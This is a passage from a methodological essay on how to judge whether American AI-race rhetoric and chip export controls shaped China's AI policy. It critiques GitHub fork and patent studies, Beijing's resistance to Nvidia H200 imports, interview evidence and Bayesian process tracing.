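The date of a rule is a poor guide to when it affected Chinese firms. After the first rule, Nvidia cut the speed of the links between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800. When BIS restricted those chips too a year later, Nvidia introduced the H20. Chinese firms could also stockpile chips and equipment when they saw a new rule coming.

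### Why a chip rule is also a message

An export control makes chips scarcer whether or not anyone in Beijing reads the justification. Chinese leaders can also infer from it how much Washington thinks the technology matters. Because a control, unlike a speech, costs American companies billions of dollars in sales, Chinese leaders who had dismissed talk of a race might start to believe it once the chips stopped coming. Part of a control's effect could therefore be due to the threat framing, which the control made more credible.

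The November 2026 export rule combines a restriction on chips with language about superintelligence. BIS (2026) announced it as a protection for "super intelligence (SI) chips", using the name that Trump had ordered agencies to adopt two months earlier. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. If Beijing now pays for more data centres at home, it may be replacing computing power that its companies used to rent in Malaysia, or it may have concluded from the new name that Washington is pursuing superintelligence. Comparing dates can't separate these explanations, because BIS used the name in the same announcement as the restriction.

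Duller language would only partly solve the problem, because Chinese officials could still infer from a control written entirely in technical terms that Washington sees advanced chips as decisive.

### Four American measures and the copying of code

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, measured how programmers reacted to American policy. Their data come from GitHub, a website where programmers publish software projects, called repositories. A programmer who wants to use or change someone else's project often makes a personal copy, called a fork, and GitHub records when. Jin and colleagues counted forks in the five weeks on either side of four events:

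- the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking
- the export controls of 7 October 2022
- the expanded controls of 17 October 2023
- the further controls of 2 December 2024

They compared each week with the one just before the event. In the series they associate with China, weekly forks of repositories related to large language models rose by 0.143 per repository, or about one extra fork per repository every seven weeks. In the American series, they rose by 0.012.

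Subtracting one rise from the other is a difference-in-differences, meaning the change in an affected group minus the change in a comparison group over the same period:

0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131.

The subtraction removes anything that raised both series by the same amount, such as steady growth in GitHub's use. The remainder is the effect of the events only if the two series would otherwise have moved in parallel.

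Chinese programmers might simply have become more active on GitHub in general. To allow for this, Jin and colleagues also used a triple difference, which subtracts the China–US gap for repositories that have nothing to do with language models:

(China, LLM − US, LLM) − (China, other − US, other),

where each term is a change since the week before the event. If the gap for other software had widened by 0.050 (an invented figure), the triple difference would be 0.131 − 0.050 = 0.081. The study plots the triple difference week by week. The China–US gap in forks was widest around the export controls that directly limited computing power. Jin and colleagues interpret this as Chinese developers turning to models that they can run and modify themselves when access to foreign technology becomes uncertain, though they describe the link as an association.

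### How far the fork counts can be trusted

The study infers a programmer's country from the time of day at which they fork a repository. It counts forks made in hour 17 or earlier as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the study does too, the "Chinese" hours run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing, but they also include the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York.

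The hours counted as Chinese make up 18 of the 24, so if a new wave of interest in language models had spread forks evenly around the clock, three-quarters of the extra forks would have counted as Chinese. The actual share was 0.143 / (0.143 + 0.012), or about 92%, assuming both averages cover the same repositories. The long "Chinese" day therefore can't explain the whole gap, but a surge in forks from Bangalore or Berlin could explain the rest. The triple difference would not remove such a surge if it were limited to language model repositories.

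Another distortion is that the week before the October 2022 controls was China's National Day holiday, so Chinese activity would have picked up afterwards even without the controls. The comparison with other software corrects for this only if the holiday reduced both kinds of forks by the same number.

New model releases are a more serious problem. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, 24 days after the fourth event and inside the window. By 29 December, an article that Abiri cites had called DeepSeek's work a breakthrough because it needed so little computing power. Chinese programmers may well have been more excited than American programmers by a Chinese model, in which case the difference-in-differences estimate of the export controls' effect would include that extra excitement. The first window has a similar problem, since the image generator Stable Diffusion came out 13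 days after the CHIPS Act and the study's list of repositories covers generative AI.

These problems can be fixed. Many GitHub users state their location, so a researcher could recount the forks for users who say they are in China or the United States. Leaving out the fourth event would show how much of the result depends on DeepSeek. Repeating the analysis on placebo dates would show how often the gap widens when the US government takes no action.

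Jin and colleagues also report that Chinese researchers published more on running AI efficiently after October 2022, relative to American researchers. They plot the difference between the two groups' paper counts on each topic, relative to the third quarter of 2022. If Chinese researchers were publishing more on AI generally, that difference would grow for almost every topic without any change in their priorities. The share of Chinese AI papers on efficiency would be a better measure. ChatGPT also appeared within weeks of the controls and gave researchers everywhere a reason to shrink large models.

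The CHIPS Act came with much talk about competing with China, but it did not stop anyone in China from buying chips. If programmers' forking did change more in response to the export controls than to the Act, restrictions mattered more to them than competitive talk did. However, the Act is a single event, and its window overlaps with that of the next event.

### Studies of firms and patents

*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) covers an earlier period, from 2000 to 2021. Patents cite the inventions they build on, so the paper measures integration by how often each country's patents cite the other's. The two countries are fully integrated if each country's patents cite the other's as often as their own, and fully decoupled if neither country's patents cite the other's. By this measure, the countries became steadily more integrated after 2000, although China's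 dependence on American technology peaked around 2009 and then declined.

Han and colleagues then used difference-in-differences to measure how publicly listed Chinese firms fared after Washington put companies in their sector on the Entity List. Firms in sanctioned sectors did worse, as did downstream firms, whose technology builds on that of the sanctioned sectors. Upstream firms, whose inventions the sanctioned sectors draw on, became more productive and produced more original work. In their summary of the research, Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) argue that sanctions can therefore undermine their own purpose.

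They also found that Chinese firms in more decoupled sectors filed more patents but earned less. SCCEI's *How Does “Decoupling” Affect Firm Performance and Innovation*, a Stanford brief on the 2022 version of the paper, reports that productivity and market value fell after two to three years. American firms lost about half as much value.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, asked whether American restrictions had affected all technologies or only a few. They counted the patents that Americans filed in China and that Chinese applicants filed in the United States, every month from 2015 to 2020, across 39,076 narrow fields. After Washington imposed its first tariffs in January 2018, American filings in China fell by only about 5% overall, and Chinese filings in the United States barely changed. But the researchers also used a machine-learning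 method to sort the fields by how much filings had changed, and they report that American filings fell by 66% in one group of fields and Chinese filings by 45% in another.

Those two percentages are too high. The estimates behind them are −0.662 and −0.454 on a logarithmic scale, and

1 − e^(−0.662) ≈ 0.48 and 1 − e^(−0.454) ≈ 0.36.

The 48% and 36% figures measure the fall in one plus the number of filings, because the team added one to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The average field had less than one American filing a month, so the percentage fall in actual filings could be quite different. When Yang and colleagues instead compared the hard-hit fields with filings from or to other places, the estimated fall in American filings ranged from 12% to 90%, depending on the statistical model.

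Sorting fields by their outcome also always produces a group that did badly. The same method found groups in which filings rose by nearly as much as they fell in the hard-hit ones. Some evidence suggests that the hard-hit groups are more than noise, since the two groups shared 1,372 fields and would share about 400 by chance if they were unrelated.

Neither patent study covers the chip controls of October 2022, since their data end in 2021 and 2020. A more serious problem is that a difference-in-differences design can estimate the effect of a sanction well but not the effect of a threat framing that reaches every firm. When a president says that America must beat China in AI, both sanctioned and unsanctioned Chinese firms hear it. The design subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other, which removes any effect the speech had on both.

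Most importantly, these studies measure what firms, inventors and programmers do rather than what governments decide. A programmer in Shenzhen can fork a repository without any official knowing, and a company that loses its American supplier will look for another regardless of what the Politburo believes about AGI. Upstream firms may have improved because Beijing gave them money, which would be a state response, or because their customers suddenly needed them. Chinese listed companies disclose the government grants they receive, so a researcher could repeat the Entity List comparison with grants as the outcome, which would at least measure a decision made by officials.

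### The comparison that would separate them

To separate words from controls, a researcher needs to see how Beijing behaves under each combination of the two.

| | New controls | No new controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat framing** | October 2022, October 2023, December 2024, November 2026 | Late 2017 to early 2019, in part; November 2024, for thirteen days |
| **No threat framing** | A 2015 listing over supercomputers | China's chip policy of 2014 |

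All four combinations of framing and controls matter because the effect of framing may depend on whether controls are in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese state spending on AI would rise by 5 points with neither, 7 with framing alone, 20 with controls alone and 30 with both. Framing then adds 2 points without controls and 10 with them. A researcher who knew only the figures for neither and both could not tell how much of the 25-point difference came from framing.

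Several historical cases fall in the top left cell, and hardly any fall in the others. The example with neither threat framing nor broad chip controls comes from 2014, when Beijing issued a national policy to build a world-leading chip industry, covering the whole supply chain, by 2030. Nobody in Washington was yet talking about an AI race, and the controls were eight years away. Some of Beijing's current spending on chip factories would therefore probably have happened anyway.

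The best example of an export control without talk of an AI race is from 2015, when BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List for its role in supercomputing and related nuclear activities. The stated reason was nuclear weapons, not AI. The following year China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, then the world's fastest computer, which ran on Chinese processors. Although this looks like a response to the listing, the listing may have changed little, because Chinese engineers had been developing that line of processors for years.

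Cases of threat framing without export controls are the most important for testing the self-fulfilling claim, and the hardest to find. Race talk began in 2017, before Washington had restricted many Chinese AI companies, but Beijing was then carrying out its own AI plan, and a trade war began in January 2018. Controls have been in place continuously since October 2022, so for the years since, researchers can only look for periods when Washington added no new ones.

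### When Washington offered the chips again

The years 2025 and 2026 come closest to that missing case, because Washington relaxed some export controls while it kept describing AI as a race. Abiri notes a May 2025 Senate hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", and the AI Action Plan followed in July. Rendall and colleagues record that in September 2026 Trump was still insisting that America was "leading China, and all others".

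The main accounts of Chinese behaviour predict different reactions to such an offer.

| What drives Beijing | Expected reaction to the chips |
|---|---|
| The cost of the controls | Buy them, and push less hard for Chinese chips |
| Belief in a close race to AGI | Buy as many as possible, and keep pushing for Chinese chips |
| A long-term aim of self-sufficiency | Limit purchases to protect Chinese chipmakers |

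Beijing mostly rejected the chips. After Washington approved the H20 in 2025, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it, effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip designed for China and accused the company of breaking antitrust law. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, but Chinese officials resisted it too. TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in January customs officers told agents the chip could not enter the country. Other officials told companies not to buy it unless they had to.

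Nvidia still had not sold any H200 chips to China in late February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but they reportedly held back after guidance from Beijing (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

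Beijing relented slightly in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, which each had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, and Nvidia had stopped shipping. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* adds, again citing Reuters, that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the reported price of about $27,000 each, the chips would cost some $16 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of H200 sales to Chinese customers in the quarter to late October.

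Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200 chips, worth about $54 billion, before Beijing stepped in. Anyone who measured the Chinese response by these orders would have inferred the opposite of the government's position.

The refusals count against the idea that Beijing is simply making up for chips it cannot get, since it kept pushing Chinese chips when better American ones were available. They also count against the strong form of the self-fulfilling claim, because a government that expected AGI to settle the contest within a few years would presumably take every good chip it could get and worry about its suppliers later. Letting companies use H200s abroad reduced what Beijing gave up, but it still seems to have put its chip industry ahead of faster AI progress at home. The best explanation is the goal of self-sufficiency, which Beijing already had in 2014.

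American words may still have contributed, because the race talk gave Chinese officials a reason to distrust the offer. The loosening can't rule this out, and it is an imperfect test for several other reasons.

Washington loosened only part of the controls. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), the H200 is roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which stayed off limits. The Congressional Research Service notes that Beijing was reportedly pressing for access to high-bandwidth memory, which would help China make its own AI chips. Beijing may have been holding out for access to that memory.

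Past export controls also keep influencing buyers after Washington lifts them. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the controls, but BIS restricted it in April 2025 and approved it again four months later. A buyer who has been through that would want a domestic supplier even if American officials never mentioned a race again. The signals were still mixed in January 2026. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that Congress was discussing limits on remote access to chips just as Washington reopened H200 sales.

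China also helped bring about the loosening. In July 2025 BIS dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. When the country under study can bargain over the treatment, its later behaviour may be part of that bargain. Reuters' sources did not know whether Beijing wanted to block the H200, help Chinese chipmakers or gain leverage in talks. Engadget also mentions a worry that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities, because they had to pass through the United States so that Washington could collect its 25%.

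Comparing the H200 with other American products would help show whether talk of an AI race affected how Chinese officials treated it. If officials steer Chinese buyers away from ordinary American car or phone chips just as firmly, such talk explains little of their treatment of the H200. If they are much stricter about AI chips, the framing and the chips' greater military value are both possible causes.

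### When controls hide the response

Export controls can also change what outsiders can see. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI and its partners, collects public information on about 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019 and 2025. A dataset of this kind could show whether China was concentrating computing power for a race to AGI. It puts China's share of the total performance at 15%, compared with 75% for the United States.

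In the late 2010s and early 2020s, Chinese announcements of new supercomputers often led to American sanctions on the owners. Pilz and colleagues think this is probably why China began to publish less. In 2022 it stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers. The chip controls gave owners another reason not to disclose their machines, especially if they were using smuggled chips. The number of Chinese machines added to the dataset each year fell in 2021 and 2022 and rose again in 2024.

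A researcher who took those counts at face value might conclude that China slowed down just as American rhetoric and controls intensified. Pilz and colleagues argue that secrecy did little harm to their coverage, because their totals stayed between 10% and 20% of all Chinese computing power as estimated by IDC, a market research firm.

That range is too wide for measuring a response. If China's true capacity doubled from 100 units to 200 while the visible share fell from 20% to 10%, the dataset would show 20 units both times, and a large response would look like none. Dates are also uncertain, because owners may wait months to announce a machine, and Pilz and colleagues usually have to use the date of the first report.

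An owner who only wants to stay off the Entity List would hide large computers from public lists, and an analyst might mistake their disappearance for a sign of a secret race to AGI. Chip production figures, satellite images and electricity use are better evidence, because they depend less on what owners choose to announce.

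## Interviews with officials and experts, and tracing single decisions

Beijing doesn't publish minutes of the meetings where it settles AI policy. Directives, dates and chip purchases show the results of those meetings, but to learn whether anyone there brought up an American speech, a researcher has to ask someone who attended or who heard about it soon afterwards. Unlike most public texts, interviews can reveal what officials read, what they believed and which arguments won.

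Readers' beliefs are especially hard to infer from texts. In January 2026 Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of advanced AI that also harshly criticises the Chinese Communist Party. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that AI Era, an influential account on the Chinese app WeChat, summarised it the next day. The summary was sympathetic, called Amodei "gentle and elegant" and stressed the danger of the technology itself. A researcher could record this as a threat framing that reached China within a day, but would have to interview readers to learn whether it made them afraid of America, of AI or of neither.

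### Why the answers can mislead

The Chinese experts foreigners interview tend to go to international conferences, speak English and care about AI safety. An official who allocates a ministry's computing budget has little reason to meet an American visitor. Interviews therefore probably over-represent people who pay close attention to Washington.

Interviewees also have to be careful because the Chinese state suppresses dissent, as Lawfare points out. According to the essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, savvy experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and a prominent person may repeat an assigned message without believing it. There is more room for debate before the top leadership has settled on a view, so the same adviser might speak more frankly before that point than after it. The setting also matters. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum* about the July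 2026 World AI Conference, Samm Sacks of New America noted that officials and academics spoke carefully on the main stage, while smaller sessions discussed how to govern AI agents in more depth.

Memory is another problem. The US imposed its chip controls in October 2022, less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An adviser interviewed in 2026 about what alarmed colleagues that winter may well merge the two events, or remember the one that later seemed more important.

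Chinese interviewees also have an interest in blaming American rhetoric. A commentary from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains that Washington increasingly treats China's most advanced AI as a strategic threat, though it sees contradictions in both countries' policies. An adviser who makes a similar complaint to an American visitor takes no risk and may hope that the visitor will repeat it in Washington. Officials can also have a motive to play down the effect of American rhetoric, because admitting that an American speech changed a national plan would make the leadership look easily influenced.

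Conversations during visits to China can reflect the aims of both visitors and hosts. Three American policy researchers, Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren, travelled there in the spring of 2026 and made "the American case" on the risk of losing control of AI, as they explain in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026). A counterpart who agreed with them may have done so partly out of politeness. *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, an account of a May 2026 tour of Chinese AI companies with Western experts, warns that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression. The Beijing News quoted one anonymous host as calling the visit a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas.

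### Asking better questions

An interviewer learns more by asking several people about one decision than by asking one person about Chinese policy in general. The informants should have different interests. For a safety rule, they might be an adviser who wanted it stricter, an official from a ministry that opposed it and a company lawyer who commented on the draft. If their accounts agree, that is strong evidence, unless they are all repeating the same newspaper commentary.

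Officials find it harder to answer questions about dates and drafts with a slogan. According to Transformer, the Five-Year Plan that China released in March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Someone who helped draft the plan could give any answer when asked whether American talk about AGI had influenced it. But if the interviewer asks which draft first contained that phrase, who proposed it and what it replaced, other people can check the answers. If the phrase was already in a draft from the summer of 2024, it cannot have been a response to the US-China Commission's call that November for an AGI Manhattan Project.

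Interviewers can also ask indirectly. They might first ask what people in the ministry were worried about at the time, and note whether the informant brings up American speeches unprompted. They can also ask what colleagues thought, which lets informants report an unwelcome opinion without admitting they hold it.

A list experiment estimates how many respondents think a particular reason mattered, without any of them having to say so. Half the respondents see four possible reasons for a policy and say only how many of them mattered. The others do the same with a list that adds "statements by American leaders". If the first group averages 2.1 reasons and the second 2.4 (invented figures), about 30% of respondents thought the American statements mattered. The method needs far more respondents than a dozen advisers. Even with 50 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin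 of error would be around 40 percentage points.

### What witnesses have said about AI in China

The testimony that most directly supports the self-fulfilling claim comes from Sacks, who recalled a Chinese participant in Shanghai saying in 2025 that the AI Action Plan made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails. Sacks repeated the remark to a journalist, who published it the following year. The article doesn't identify the participant or the guardrail. The participant may have argued for guardrails personally or may only have known people who did. Because the article also argues that the race narrative is harmful, it probably would not have quoted a participant who was unconcerned about the Action Plan.

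Other evidence suggests that the advocates were already struggling. In June 2025, a month before the Action Plan, Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the obstacles facing CnAISDA, China's new AI safety body, which included hawkish attitudes in both countries and the Trump administration's preference for talking about opportunity rather than safety, as well as the Chinese leadership's priority of economic growth. Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, adds in the DigiChina forum that decision makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and began to talk about it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. The advocates also did not lose everything after the Action Plan. Less than two months later, China's internet regulator published a safety framework that included a warning about AI competing with humanity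 for control, though the participant may have had stricter rules in mind.

Kwan Yee Ng, who works for the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, is a named source and closer to the Chinese debate. Ng told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". This is a general judgement from someone whose work is to promote safety, and it does not identify a decision that would have gone differently without that framing.

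Will Knight of WIRED visited Chinese labs and a Beijing conference in the summer of 2026. On the magazine's podcast, Knight said that people there seemed to feel they were competing with the United States and under a lot of pressure from Trump, but saw "less of a zero-sum game". Researchers also seemed less excited about AGI than Americans and more interested in making AI agents useful and reliable. Knight presented these as impressions, and people talking to an American reporter have reason to sound relaxed. If the impressions are right, Chinese researchers have heard the threat framing but are not convinced by it.

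Knight's more specific examples concern American actions rather than words. Many people now use Huawei's AI hardware because they doubt Nvidia will remain a reliable supplier. One cybersecurity researcher could not work with American colleagues because of restrictions on their side.

Researchers can count the same testimony twice when one outlet repeats another's reporting. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* cites WIRED's experts on the dangers of competing without cooperating, and quotes one of them as saying that AI "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". The speaker was Stephen Casper, an MIT computer scientist who was speaking at the Beijing conference, but researchers might mistake him for a Chinese source.

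Engineers at leading Chinese labs told Mint in September 2026 that they still trailed American labs by months or more, and some thought an existential threat looked distant. People who believe they are behind have a reason to hurry even if nobody in Washington talks about a race.

Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, gives the most precise first-hand account of a decision. According to *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, he has said in interviews that he decided to start hiring language model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular. His account is more believable because it is slightly awkward in a country whose state media celebrate home-grown innovation. Sihao Huang, a researcher who was in Beijing when ChatGPT appeared, told 80,000 Hours that policymakers there scrambled to react to it.

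Company leaders are less reliable guides to what the state intends. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Chinese lab leaders at the 2026 conference in Shanghai told visitors the government was not pressing them to close their models. Press reports said that Beijing was considering restrictions. Both accounts could be accurate if officials had not yet told the labs what they were considering.

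American experts on China add informed opinion, though the two quoted here were not describing Chinese meetings they had attended. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, said people on both sides use the race idea to advance their aims, but it is "more baked into the dynamic in China". Kyle Chan of Brookings described the Chinese there as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they take AI very seriously but are not fixated on AGI. Edelman's remark fits the view that the race was already under way, and Chan's fits the view that Beijing acts for domestic reasons.

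| Witness | Closest decision | What they named as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two anonymous advisers on the 2017 AI plan | A state plan, on which they advised | AlphaGo's victories |
| Liang Wenfeng | His own company's | ChatGPT |
| Sihao Huang | Policymakers' reactions, seen from outside | ChatGPT |
| Participant quoted by Sacks | A policy debate, with no decision named | The US AI Action Plan |
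| Researchers who met Knight | Their own research and hardware | American restrictions |
| Engineers at Chinese labs | Their own work | Trailing American labs |
| Edelman and Chan | None in China | Chinese politics and economic aims |

The two advisers on the 2017 plan were the sources closest to a state decision. They pointed to a new capability rather than anything an American had said, but the plan came before most of the American talk of a race. Nobody seems to have published interviews with several Chinese officials about a single, more recent AI decision.

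### What American experts believe and what they say

Americans are easier to interview, and their answers can help content analysts interpret the texts they count. A think-tank writer may describe China as a grave threat out of belief or to get a job in government. Sacks told Transformer that it was an "open secret" in Washington that almost any proposal can succeed if its backers link it to China.

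Cerny and Truex (*Under Pressure*, 2024) measured how common this is. In 2023 they emailed 7,841 people at 102 American think tanks and other organisations, and 495 (6.3%) completed the survey. They also interviewed 55 foreign policy professionals. In an experiment within the survey, a random half of the respondents had to type in their names before answering, while the rest were told that they were anonymous. If people exaggerate their hawkishness (their support for a confrontational policy) to protect their reputations, the named group should give more hawkish answers.

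On average, giving a name did not make answers more hawkish. Most of the differences between the two groups were too small to distinguish from zero, though named respondents were perhaps slightly more likely to call China an enemy. Near the end, the survey asked whether respondents or their colleagues had ever felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy. About 22% (108 people) said yes. Seventy-five respondents described an example, and in 60 of these the pressure was to be more hawkish or critical. Among those who reported pressure, giving a name made answers more hawkish by roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale.

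That last result is fragile. Cerny and Truex had not planned the comparison in advance, and they asked about pressure after the experiment, so having to give a name could have affected who reported it. Dropout was also uneven. The anonymous group had 273 members, leaving only 222 in the named group, and people with favourable views of China were more likely to quit soon after being asked for their names. Their departure would make the named group look tougher on China even if nobody changed an answer. Cerny and Truex argue that the dropouts made the measured effect smaller, presumably because the people who left were the most worried about their reputations.

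The null result is limited because only the researchers could see the names, and telling two academics what you think is much less risky than telling a congressional committee.

In the interviews, outright lying about policy views seemed rare. More often, people with moderate views first agreed that China was a serious threat and then made their own argument, a habit Cerny and Truex call discourse mirroring. One interviewee guessed that colleagues inflate their hawkishness by about two points out of ten. Others rejected the idea of groupthink and pointed to fierce arguments over Taiwan. Cerny and Truex mention that they are both Democrats associated with less confrontational views on China, which may have affected who agreed to talk to them.

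The anonymous answers were milder than Washington's public language. Only about 3% wanted the president to declare a new Cold War, and about a third agreed that the United States had to act quickly to contain China. Cerny told The Wire China that people may seem more confrontational than they are because everyone uses confrontational language. A Chinese analyst who takes American think-tank reports as sincere could likewise overestimate how confrontational the writers are. This would matter for the self-fulfilling claim, since Beijing may respond to what it thinks Americans believe.

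American policymakers may privately feel threatened by China. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, surveyed 255 senior policymakers from the Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations, 231 think-tank researchers, 789 academics and 1,931 members of the public. Respondents rated how much China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure projects abroad, threatened American interests, on a scale from 0 to 6. The policymakers' average was 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than the other groups'. Republicans felt more threatened than Democrats in every group, by 0.28 points among the public and 1.05 among policymakers. Among think-tank researchers, security experts scored about half a point higher than the rest, while East Asia experts generally felt less threatened than other respondents.

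Lin and Ralston also showed respondents different Chinese reassurances, chosen at random. When China said it was waiving and restructuring African debts, which costs it money, think-tank researchers rated the threat half a point lower. This suggests their alarm is at least partly sincere, since it responds to evidence, but only about 58 of them would have seen each version of the text. None of the reassurances seemed to calm the policymakers, and an appeal to fairness made them feel slightly more threatened.

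Together, the two surveys suggest that a think-tank report can overstate its author's alarm yet understate that of the officials it is meant for. The comparison is loose because the questions differed and neither survey was about AI. Lin and Ralston collected their answers in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so their survey doesn't show how experts later came to see the AGI race.

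### Testing explanations of one decision

Process tracing tests a causal explanation of one decision by looking for the evidence that it and competing explanations predict. Researchers sort this evidence by how much it could prove. *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) describes a hoop test as one that an explanation must pass to stay under serious consideration. Finding smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation, but BetterEvaluation explains that not finding it only weakens the explanation. Most testimony is weaker than either kind of evidence, and political scientists call it "straw in the wind" evidence.

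In an invented example based on Sacks's story, a Chinese ministry drops a mandatory safety test for large models from a draft rule in September 2025. It may have done so because the AI Action Plan made officials afraid of slowing Chinese companies down, or because the companies had complained about the cost.

The Action Plan can only have caused the change if the test was still in the draft when Washington released the plan in July, so removal by June would rule it out. If the test was still there, both the Action Plan and testing costs remain possible explanations. A smoking gun for the Action Plan would be a meeting record in which the official who removed the test gave the plan as the reason. If the companies' concerns about costs led to the change, there should be evidence such as letters about testing costs and a revised draft soon after they arrived.

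To see the difference between these kinds of evidence more clearly, suppose that exactly one of the two explanations is right and that each starts with a probability of 0.5.

| Evidence | Probability if the Action Plan caused the change | Probability if costs did | Belief in the Action Plan if found | If shown to be absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test still in the July draft | 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0 |
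| Meeting record citing the Action Plan | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The meeting record is less conclusive if officials sometimes hide their real reasons. An official who wanted to please the companies might cite the American plan because it sounds more patriotic than a complaint about costs, much as American experts present moderate proposals in the language of threats. If that would happen one time in ten, the 0.01 in the table becomes 0.10, and finding the record raises belief to only 0.67. The researcher would then want to ask the official who lost the argument whether the test would have survived without the Action Plan.

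### How far one witness should change a reader's mind

The same arithmetic applies to what people say in interviews. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that American framing did or did not matter to some Chinese decision, so the prior probability is 0.5. An adviser then says that it did. The reader estimates that the adviser would say this with a probability of 0.6 if the framing had mattered and 0.3 if it hadn't. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability is

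(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67.

All these inputs are guesses, but anyone who finds an interview convincing has already guessed at them. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, recalls a colleague's point that Bayesian analysis makes such judgements transparent.

Now suppose the adviser has a motive to blame Washington, and there is a 50% chance that this motive would produce the same statement whatever had happened. If the framing mattered, the probability of hearing the statement rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. If it didn't, the probability rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The updated probability is then

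0.80 / (0.80 + 0.65) ≈ 0.55,

so the interview has barely moved the reader from 0.5. Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research*, pass on advice to show results for different priors, because readers start from different opinions.

| Chance that the adviser would blame Washington regardless | Prior 0.2 | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
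| 50% | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Interviewing more witnesses adds limited evidence when they have a motive to blame Washington. If three advisers each have a 50% chance of blaming Washington regardless of the true cause, their combined testimony would raise a prior of 0.5 to about 0.65, slightly less than the testimony of a single adviser with no such motive. This assumes the three speak independently; if they are all repeating one official line, the second and third add no further evidence.

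An adviser who has a motive to blame Washington but still says that American framing made no difference is much more informative. Only an adviser whose answer isn't swayed by that motive would say this, and the probability of such an adviser saying it is 0.4 if the framing mattered and 0.7 if it didn't. The updated probability that the framing mattered falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.36, however common the motive is among other advisers. A denial is much weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it. Li Meng, the vice-minister who presented the 2017 AI plan, told reporters that it was not aimed at any country, but he had every diplomatic reason to say so, and his denial should move a reader very little.

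## Survey experiments on how people react to a rival's threat language

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts, ask everyone the same questions and compare the answers. This method doesn't rely on advisers to judge whether a Chinese decision would have gone differently without an American speech, which even an honest adviser may not know.

### What random assignment solves and what it costs

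Suppose 2,000 Chinese adults take an online survey. Half of them, chosen at random, read a US president's claim that AI will decide who rules the world, and the others read a neutral statement about AI in hospitals. If 62% of the first group and 56% of the second then say that Beijing should spend more on AI (the figures are invented), the estimated effect of the president's claim is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

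ChatGPT, the chip controls and China's ageing workforce can't explain the gap, because both groups have experienced all three. Random assignment should also have divided nationalists and engineers about equally between the groups. The second group's answers therefore show how the first would have answered without the president's claim, a comparison nobody can make for China as a whole.

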